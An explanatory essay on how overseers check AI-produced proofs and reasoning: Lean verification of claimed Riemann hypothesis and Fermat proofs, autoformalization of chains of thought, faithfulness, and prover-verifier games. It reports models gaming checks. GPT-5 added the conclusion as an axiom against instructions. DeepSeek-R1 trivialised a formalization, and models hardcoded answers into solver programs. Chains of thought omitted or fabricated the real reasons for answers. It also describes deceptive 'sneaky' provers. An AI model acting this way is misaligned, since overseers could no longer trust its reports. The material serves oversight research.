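Even a short statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Buzzard gives this misstatement of it:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well-formed to compile. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes it. People usually notice this kind of mistake because nobody can prove the result. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove, such as replacing complex numbers with real ones in the Riemann hypothesis, would pass every later check.

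Some statements are far longer. A famous theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and a company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups. When Buzzard wrote his post, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

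Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument has some force, because if the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would leave the theorem true but weaker, so the proof can't rule out that kind of error.

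Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

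A formal proof can also differ from the written proof even when both have the same statement. In September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that becomes infinite in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, which undermines the use of Lean as evidence for the written argument. The mismatch doesn't show that the theorem is false, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little remaining doubt that the solution is correct.

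### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code without errors by the afternoon of its release. Dozens of others did the same and got an identical export of the finished proof. Volunteers also built it in a sandbox, with the same result.

Compiling shows that the code proves something called RiemannHypothesis. A careless or dishonest author could keep that name and change what it refers to, for instance by replacing riemannZeta with a function that has no zeros. The community therefore wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorems have exactly these statements. Sutherland's run covered 51,692 declarations, including the definitions the statements depend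 on. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte.

An author could also declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing the axiom. An axiom audit prevents this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- A proof may treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
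- A proof may pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Lean's placeholder "sorry" would also have appeared in this list, wherever in the 17 million lines it was hiding.

Five theorems passed these checks, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof doesn't cover the larger family of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

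### Twenty-eight minutes and three minutes

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes uncompressed. The Rust checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 7,500 declarations a second. Breitner had just finished con-leche when the proof appeared. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types.

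The joint statement also names Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export. By Maier's account that was slightly premature. The kernel had replayed every module, but its runs on the complete export used one thread each and had not finished by the morning of 22 November. Other checkers had accepted the export by then, so the certificate didn't depend on those runs.

Checking the export takes much less work than building the code, since Lean has already run the tactics and filled in the details. Most people can skip the build and instead download the export, compare its theorems with the challenge file, and run con-leche, which needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. If the export passes, the theorem is true, regardless of who produced the file or how.

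Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the same day Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a prose proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which an expert had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

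Volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's code by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewrite of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000.

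| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann, original | Riemann, compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | 13.4 million | 17.4 million | about 76,000 |
| Modules | – | 175,187 | 794 |
| Cost of building | nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, on 96 cores | 21 hours on a large rented machine | 1 to 2 hours on 12 cores |

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his checks of both versions at the University of Waterloo. All 794 modules of the compact edition compiled, and its theorems depend on the same three axioms. Comparator then took five hours to match the five statements and run six kernels, all of which accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computers don't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check inside one and got the same result.

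More than 99 per cent of the code was gone, but the statement was identical to the original. The experts' work on it still applied, so nobody had to read it again, and programs could do the rest.

### What larger libraries would cost

The size of the Fermat proof made it hard to check. In August Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set a group of Claude agents to formalize the known proof, and they finished in 11 days. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in the result. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his own machine soon ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had compiled it.

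De Moura warns that outside checking in its present form won't scale, and reports that people are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. The Riemann export is about 3.5 kilobytes per line of source code. At that rate, the export for a billion lines would be 3.5 terabytes, and con-leche would need almost 3 terabytes of memory to check it. Hales mentions a project whose founder invites people to imagine a trillion lines. At the same rate, the export for a trillion lines would be larger than the certificate for Schur number five.

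Rewriting can help, as the compact proof shows, but a library has to keep every theorem someone might want to use. De Moura's team plans to recheck only what has changed, which looks more promising because most of a library stays the same from day to day.

### Certified before anyone understood it

Alpöge and his collaborators released two other results on 20 November, both about fluids. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, orders the three results by how well people have "digested" them. The first fluid result has a readable paper, and the second has one that still needs work. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean.

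People could soon describe the proof's outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first proves that certain sums over the primes stay below a ceiling. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would push a sum through that ceiling. The third rules out zeros to the left of the line too, because a symmetry of the zeta function pairs each of them with one to the right. The second and third parts use familiar methods, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft he wrote with several AI models, reduces the first part to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

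Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls that belief an appeal to authority. He doesn't claim to know a result until he has studied it and tried to doubt it. This standard is demanding, since mathematicians routinely cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Lean also differs from most authorities because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat its check.

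Avigad and colleagues are more concerned with what people can do with a proof. When a company used AI to formalize a result on sphere packing, the people already working on it found the code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and started again. Buzzard makes a similar point in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He was already 99.9 per cent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he learned almost nothing about mathematics from the formal proof. He is continuing with his own version, which he wants people to be able to explore.

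In a September post, Tao (2026) had raised a more worrying possibility, that an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A solution would hardly change how engineers model fluids, and mathematicians valued the problem mostly for the ideas it might lead to.

These are good reasons to want an explanation, but many uses of a theorem don't require one. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors, without having to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for primes never makes a mistake if the generalized hypothesis holds. Programmers who use his test need to know which version of the hypothesis has been proved, but not why it is true.

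### Reading the claim before the argument

An overseer with an hour to review a model's work should usually spend most of it on the claim. Suppose a city asks whether every home is within 15 minutes' walk of a pharmacy. The model answers yes and supplies 200,000 routes, which a program can check. The claim is one sentence: "For every address in the land register, the walking time to the nearest licensed pharmacy is at most 15 minutes."

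The overseer should find out where each term comes from. "Licensed pharmacy" is safe if it refers to a list that the health department already maintains. "Walking time" might be unsafe, because the city's database could store 0 whenever the route planner finds no route. A farm with no footpath would then count as zero minutes from a pharmacy, much as Lean's 1/0 produced a value for ζ(1). The overseer can catch this by trying the definition on a few addresses with obvious answers, including one that should fail.

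It also helps to finalize the claim before the model starts and keep it in a file the model can't change. The model can then replace all its routes without giving the overseer anything new to read. If the model asks to add a term, such as "accessible home", the overseer has to read its definition as carefully as the original claim, because the model could use it to leave out the homes that are too far away.

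## Translating a model's reasoning steps into logic

Each step of a language model's prose reasoning needs its own formal statement, whereas the Riemann hypothesis needed only one, which many people read. Nobody has time to write a statement for every step, so researchers have a model do the translation, which they call autoformalization. Most of their systems split the chain of thought into steps, translate each step into a formula, and run a solver to test whether the formula follows from the premises and the earlier steps.

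The solver adds the negation of the step to the premises and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If there is none, the step follows. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a step that fails this test. Managers have access to a system, Alex isn't a manager, and a model concludes that Alex has no access. The solver searches for a situation in which both premises are true and Alex has access anyway. It finds one, since engineers might have access too.

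### How VeriCoT finds unstated premises

Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises out, so a strict solver would reject most of it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a method that tries to find the missing premises. VeriCoT keeps a list of accepted formulas, which starts empty, and uses Z3, a widely used SMT solver. It treats each step of the chain as follows:

1. A model translates the step, using terms from earlier formulas. If it needs a new term, a second prompt adds one and the model tries again, up to three times. If this fails, the step is *untranslatable*.
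2. Z3 tests whether the list rules the step out. If so, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. Z3 tests whether the list implies the step. If so, VeriCoT adds the step to the list and moves on.
4. If not, a model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and drops any that conflict with the list.
5. Z3 tests whether the list and the new premises together imply the step. If they don't, the step is *ungrounded*.
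6. As an optional last check, a model judges the premises. For a premise from a document, it reads the document and decides whether the text supports it. For a common-sense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.

Suppose a county offers free bus travel to residents aged 65 or over. An application states that Rosa is 68 and owns a flat in the county, and a model concludes in three steps that she travels free.

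| Step | Formula | Premises that Z3 needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa is at least 65 | age(rosa) ≥ 65 | age(rosa) = 68 | application |
| Rosa is a resident | resident(rosa) | owns_flat(rosa) | application |
| | | for every x, if owns_flat(x), then resident(x) | common sense |
| Rosa travels free | free(rosa) | for every x, if resident(x) and age(x) ≥ 65, then free(x) | county's rule |

The prose never mentions the common-sense premise that anyone who owns a flat in the county lives there. This premise is false for people who own holiday flats. Z3 can't detect that, and the model acting as judge might accept the premise because it sounds reasonable. But an official who sees it written out will know to ask where Rosa lives.

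Even short formal premises are easy to misread. In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and VeriCoT supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. That makes Charlie at most 18 in 2023. They write that the step "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but it wouldn't, because a 14-year-old satisfies both. A contradiction also requires a lower limit, such as that Charlie is at least 17. Without one, VeriCoT should classify the step as ungrounded.

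### Most chains fail the check

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning on three datasets. ProofWriter contains puzzles with small sets of invented rules, SARA concerns tax law, and BioASQ asks biomedical questions about research abstracts. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| Task | Chains that pass | Chains that pass without added premises | Right answers among chains that pass | Right answers among the rest |
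|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 80% |

Almost every reasoning chain relied on premises it didn't state, and most failures were ungrounded steps. Passing the check is strong evidence for an answer on ProofWriter, where the rules cover everything relevant, but very weak evidence on BioASQ. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports a similar pattern of missing premises in legal reasoning, where a solver often returned "neutral" for conclusions that models had accepted, because the formulas lacked a connecting assumption.

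The model acting as judge found that the documents supported 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to them. It accepted 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises but rated only about four in five as necessary.

Feng and colleagues also returned failed chains to the model with a list of the errors and asked for a revision. The pass rate rose to 60 per cent on ProofWriter, 33 on BioASQ and 25 on SARA, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on each task, and on ProofWriter it fell. Revision is still useful if the original argument was right but incomplete, but it also helps wrong arguments pass. On ProofWriter, the share of passing chains with right answers fell from 94 to 90 per cent.

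### Checking during writing and training

VeriCoT waits for a finished chain. The system that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, describe checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must list the premises of each step, any background assumptions, and the conclusion. The step's score is

λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the assumptions are consistent and a model judges them acceptable, and 0 otherwise. Validity is 1 if Z3 confirms the inference, 0 if Z3 refutes it, and something in between if Z3 can't decide. If the score is too low, the model gets the error report and tries again. After two failed attempts LogicTrack keeps the best candidate and continues, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed.

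Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, while the share of problems with a right answer and no failed step rose by 8 to 25 points. GPT-4o-mini gained most on both measures. It was also the model used to translate the steps and judge the assumptions, so if it tends to misread a sentence in a particular way, it may make the same mistake when reasoning, translating and judging.

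They also fine-tuned three smaller models on chains that LogicTrack had corrected, hoping they would learn to check their own reasoning. All three answered more questions correctly, but that isn't good evidence that they reasoned more carefully. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 50 to 63 per cent, but the share of its steps that failed the check also rose, from 38 to about 47 per cent.

Other researchers reward valid steps directly. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles. They first had it write complete Lean proofs, but on the hard puzzles only 14 per cent of its outputs earned full marks. They then asked for a simpler record of each step, giving its number, the earlier lines it depends on, the rule it applies and its conclusion as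 a formula. The reward was 1 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with some step unverified, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 46 to 91 per cent. But another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated only 22 per cent of the outputs as having both a correct answer and valid reasoning, so about three quarters of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. With the new reward, 76 per cent of outputs met both criteria and accuracy reached 93 per cent. Chen and colleagues left out puzzles whose correct answer is "uncertain", so they didn't test whether the model can recognise when the premises don't settle the answer.

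Zhang and colleagues also require each step to cite only premises and conclusions that have already passed. During training, they trace dependencies backwards from the answer, and steps that a right answer doesn't use get no credit for it. A solver tests whether each conclusion follows from the lines it cites, and a separate program tests whether the step applies the rule it names. Training raised GLM-Z1-9B's pass rate from 83 to 95 per cent on the solver's test and from 52 to 87 per cent on the rule test.

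In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use Z3 as a scratchpad. The model writes a program in Z3's input language, reads the result and revises the program before answering. They kept a teacher model's attempts as training data only if the answer was right and at least one program ran, used the problem's content and tested something non-trivial. They count a claim as entailed only if its negation conflicts with the premises and the premises are consistent with each other. Without the second condition, a model could prove anything by adding a contradiction to the premises.

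| Method and model | Accuracy before and after | Share passing before and after | Check on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ProofWriter | 75.8% → 74.1% | 45% → 60% of chains | Model judges premises |
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, eight tasks | 70.7% → 78.5% | 63% → 81% of steps | Model judges assumptions |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, hard puzzles, compared with rewarding answers only | 91.3% → 93.0% | 22% → 76% right with valid reasoning | Data set supplies formal premises; model judges the reasoning |
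| Zhang and colleagues, GLM-Z1-9B, puzzles | 71.8% → 89.3% | 83% → 95% of steps | Data set supplies formal premises |
| Ganguly and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model, 37 tasks | 85.6% → 97.0% | 59% → 81% of Z3 runs free of errors | Automatic tests of form and content |

The two studies with ready-made formal premises skip the hardest part of the problem, translating premises into logic. Ganguly and colleagues attempt that translation, but their 37 tasks include trivia and medical exams. A solver can't confirm a medical fact, so its verdict on such questions depends on facts that the model wrote into the program.

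### A valid formula with the wrong meaning

All of these methods except those with ready-made premises rely on a model to translate the problem, and the model can mistranslate it. Suppose it had used one term, "local", both for owning a flat in the county and for living there. Rosa's residence would then follow immediately from the application, so the doubtful premise would never appear and Z3 would correctly accept the step as valid.

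*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports a very similar case. The premise of one puzzle is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the unstated fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which left nothing to prove, and its chain of thought included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Claude Opus 4.5, the study's judge model, missed the error.

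In one run of a two-stage experiment, GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, found that it couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still gave its answer as "uncertain". The instructions for the second stage told the model not to change the premises from the first. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program that compares the files from the two stages catches every such change, but it can't catch a mistranslation in the first file.

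Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the same model wrote the translation and the proof together, even with prompts meant to encourage cheating. Both models they tested usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. This is encouraging, though they didn't train either model to get proofs accepted.

Honest mistranslations are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. If a translator gets one step in ten wrong and its errors are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of translating a ten-step chain without error.

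Translation also causes correct arguments to fail the check. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed a system that translates people's written proofs into Lean. The system rarely passed a flawed proof, but it reported an error in 11 of 56 proofs that were completely correct. A person whose correct work fails about one time in five may soon ignore the system's reports.

Several methods look for mistranslations. *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step by two routes and flags steps where the results conflict. Like any second checker, this helps if the two routes make different mistakes. In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) test a formula by checking what it implies. For example, "Every nurse on the ward is certified" should imply that Ann is certified if she is a nurse on the ward, but not that everyone in the hospital is certified. If the translator wrote "some nurse" by mistake,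 the first test would fail. Suo and Emami generate their tests from a correct formula. An overseer usually doesn't have one, but could write a few tests by hand for the most important terms.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. They point out that no program can always decide whether two formulas of first-order logic are equivalent. The more basic obstacle is that the original is an English sentence, and somebody has to decide what it means before there is a second formula to compare.

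The trusted base also includes Z3, a large program. To confirm that a step follows without trusting Z3, an overseer would need a certificate like those SAT solvers produce. Certificates would be useful, but they wouldn't detect any of the mistranslations above, which are probably far more common than errors in Z3.

### Models that solve the problem while translating it

The purpose of translating a problem is to have a program solve it reliably. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models leave the solving to the program. They asked three reasoning models to write programs that would solve timetabling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles, and told the models not to solve the problems themselves.

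In 85 per cent of 2,000 attempts, the model worked on the solution anyway before writing the program. In one toy example, Ann, Bob and Cy need seats in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A model might try Ann in chair 1, Bob in 2 and Cy in 3, find that this works, and only then write the program. Usually the program searched for the answer again, so the model's earlier work was redundant. But 9 per cent of the programs that ran took something from the model's own solution, and 47 of them just printed it.

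A program that only prints a fixed answer, such as "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3", passes any test that checks only the output if the answer is right. All 26 such programs with a correct solution passed, and none of the 19 with a wrong solution gave the right answer. Programs that ran a search gave the right answer in 32 per cent of the cases where the model had made a mistake. An overseer who believes a solver found such a printed answer would therefore be trusting the model's unaided reasoning.

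Warning the models in the prompt reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the data worked much better. On the timetabling problems, Amonkar and colleagues replaced each name, time and place with a placeholder such as Person1 or T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97 per cent of the text in which models did the solver's work, and accuracy didn't fall. The method works only when a problem's data can be separated from its rules, as in a roster or a budget but not in most legal arguments.

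### Valid arguments and the reasons behind an answer

Suppose a school asks a model to recommend a caterer that charges less than £4 a meal, has a certified kitchen and delivers by noon. The model recommends Green's, and a solver confirms from accurate records that Green's meets all three conditions. The school can rely on that conclusion however the model arrived at it. But perhaps five other caterers also qualify, and the model chose Green's because it had read in an email that the head teacher likes the owner. The proof would be the same, so checking it wouldn't reveal why the model chose Green's over the others.

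A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. (Papers on translation also call a formula faithful if it keeps a sentence's meaning.) *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the chain. One test is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the chain.

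Validity and faithfulness are independent. A model can report its real reasoning even when that reasoning is invalid, and it can write a valid proof of an answer it reached for other reasons.

Experiments suggest that chains often omit what influenced the answer. Researchers typically put a hint in the prompt, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the chain mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation, which showed that the model had sometimes made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it was given. This was not visible in the model's text.

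Some of the evidence is positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to perform well. This makes sense, since a model that can't do a long calculation in one go has to write down the intermediate results and use them. A model's written reasoning is therefore probably a better record of how it solved a hard scheduling problem than of why it preferred one of six acceptable caterers.

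Rewarding formal validity doesn't ensure that a model's written steps are how it reached its answer. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, a model gets full reward for a right answer with verified steps, even if it found the answer first and wrote the steps afterwards. This matters if the overseer reads the chain to predict what the model will do next or to find out whether it is pursuing some other goal, but not if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right.

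When the choice itself matters, the school can make the answer depend on the written argument. The model turns the three conditions into a program without seeing the caterers' names or the email. The school then runs the program on its own records and, following a rule it set in advance, picks the cheapest caterer that qualifies. The model's opinion of Green's can no longer affect the result, though someone at the school still has to confirm that the program tests only the three conditions.

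## Prover-verifier games, training a model to write for a weaker checker

People and smaller models have to judge most of what language models write as prose, because nobody translates it into formal logic. Developers can make this easier by training the large model to write for a weaker checker. To keep the model from learning to exploit the checker's mistakes, they can use a prover-verifier game, in which they also train the checker (the "verifier") on arguments meant to deceive it.

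### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, each 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contains a plus sign. The checker has to decide whether the plus is a particular colour, but can examine only part of the grid. The prover sees the whole grid and sends a message, which the checker may use to choose where to look.

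Training rewards the checker for right answers and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. If the checker gives "yes" a probability p, the prover's loss is always −log p. The checker's loss is −log p when the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no". The networks therefore cooperate on grids where the right answer is "yes" and compete on the rest. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if the plus had the right colour. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch, which the checker examined and rejected.

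The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues searched eight versions of the game for equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Checker commits first, before seeing the problem | Every equilibrium is sound and complete |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the problem | Some equilibria are sound and complete, but in others the checker ignores the prover |
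| Prover commits first, then the checker, before seeing the problem | The prover does best by sending useless messages |
| Checker sees the problem before committing | The checker can adopt a fixed answer that happens to be right |

The prover can get a lower loss by sending uninformative messages. Suppose "yes" is the right answer half the time, and informative messages lead the checker to give "yes" a probability of 90 per cent when that answer is right and 10 per cent when it is wrong. The prover's average loss is then (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)/2, or about 1.20. If the messages contain no information, the checker gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent every time, and the prover's average loss is about 0.69.

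A checker that commits to a strategy first has to allow for the prover's best response, which will exploit any weakness in the checker and cause errors. If a sound and complete way of checking is available, the checker can remove those errors by switching to it, so a checker with a weakness can't be at equilibrium.

This guarantee requires that such a way of checking exists, that the checker can learn it, and that training reaches an exact equilibrium. Neural network training rarely gives that assurance, so Anil and colleagues froze the trained checker and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by adjusting the prover's messages directly. On the plus task, the checker's precision was 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second, where 1 is perfect. A checker trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer had a precision of 0. They acknowledge that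 their attacks may have missed some false proofs.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions to school mathematics

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models, using models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. One large model played two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones, and both had to convince a small checker. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

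Each round of training had two phases:

1. They trained the checker to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the initial model and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this checker, on a separate set of problems.

Both models went back to their original weights at the start of every round, so only the checker's training examples changed.

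The prover's reward for a solution depended on how the solution's score compared with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If the score was at or below the average, the reward was −1. If it was above the average, the reward was the difference, made negative if the solution didn't suit the prover's role. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

| Solution | Checker's score | Margin over average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
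|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| incorrect | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| correct | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| incorrect | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses reward for a correct solution that the checker scores low. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a tiny model could tell them apart, so the checker could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. With the reward in the table, the tiny model did little better than chance by the last round.

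Kirchner and colleagues published the models' relative sizes but not their actual sizes. In the main run, the checker was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used in pretraining. Checkers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar results. With a checker a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. For example, it answered "385 dollars" to a problem that asked for the age of a girl's father. A checker as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers can't rule out that other training settings would have helped in both cases.

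### Results for the small checker and for people

The sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find incorrect solutions that convinced the checker. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of them beat a checker one hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but two of the three could still beat a checker one thousandth the prover's size until round 4.

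The remaining errors became harder to spot. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution sets the problem up properly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each person pays $100 instead of $75.

To test whether the training also helped people, the researchers had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgments of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. The contractors saw one solution at a time, not two competing arguments as in a debate. They struggled to judge solutions from a model trained only to get right answers. Those solutions worked through each problem in several ways and later became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end,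 they judged them about as well as those of the initial model, which got fewer answers right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) says in summary that training "made the text easier for humans to evaluate". That is true compared with the earlier rounds and with the model trained only for right answers, but compared with the initial model, the game preserved legibility without improving it.

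There is less evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

### The legibility tax and a separate translator

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for right answers. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that it was partly avoidable, because they had made the model use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the checker. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

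Kim and Lee tested this suggestion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then left it unchanged. A second copy of Llama 2, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions for a checker with 1.5 billion parameters. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it was given the right answer and had to argue for a different one. The rewards resembled those of Kirchner and colleagues, but a rewrite that broke the rule for its role, such as a faithful one that changed the solver's answer, earned a fixed penalty. Training ran for eight rounds on 16,000 problems.

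| System | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but this is less impressive than it looks because its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game isn't quite fair either. Kim and Lee point out that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor result.

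The translator is worth having only if its versions are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee observed that the versions became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on people. They list a human study as future work, along with trying other rewards and training settings and letting the single model reason before it writes.

One of their examples suggests that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gave the figures 42 and 126 and then the answer 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two figures and the answer 126. The checker has to do the addition itself to tell which answer is right, although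 the solver had written it out.

### Self-proving models, with a checker nobody trains

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train only the prover. Their checker is a fixed algorithm, and a person proves in advance that it is sound. They require that for every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y,

Pr[the checker accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s,

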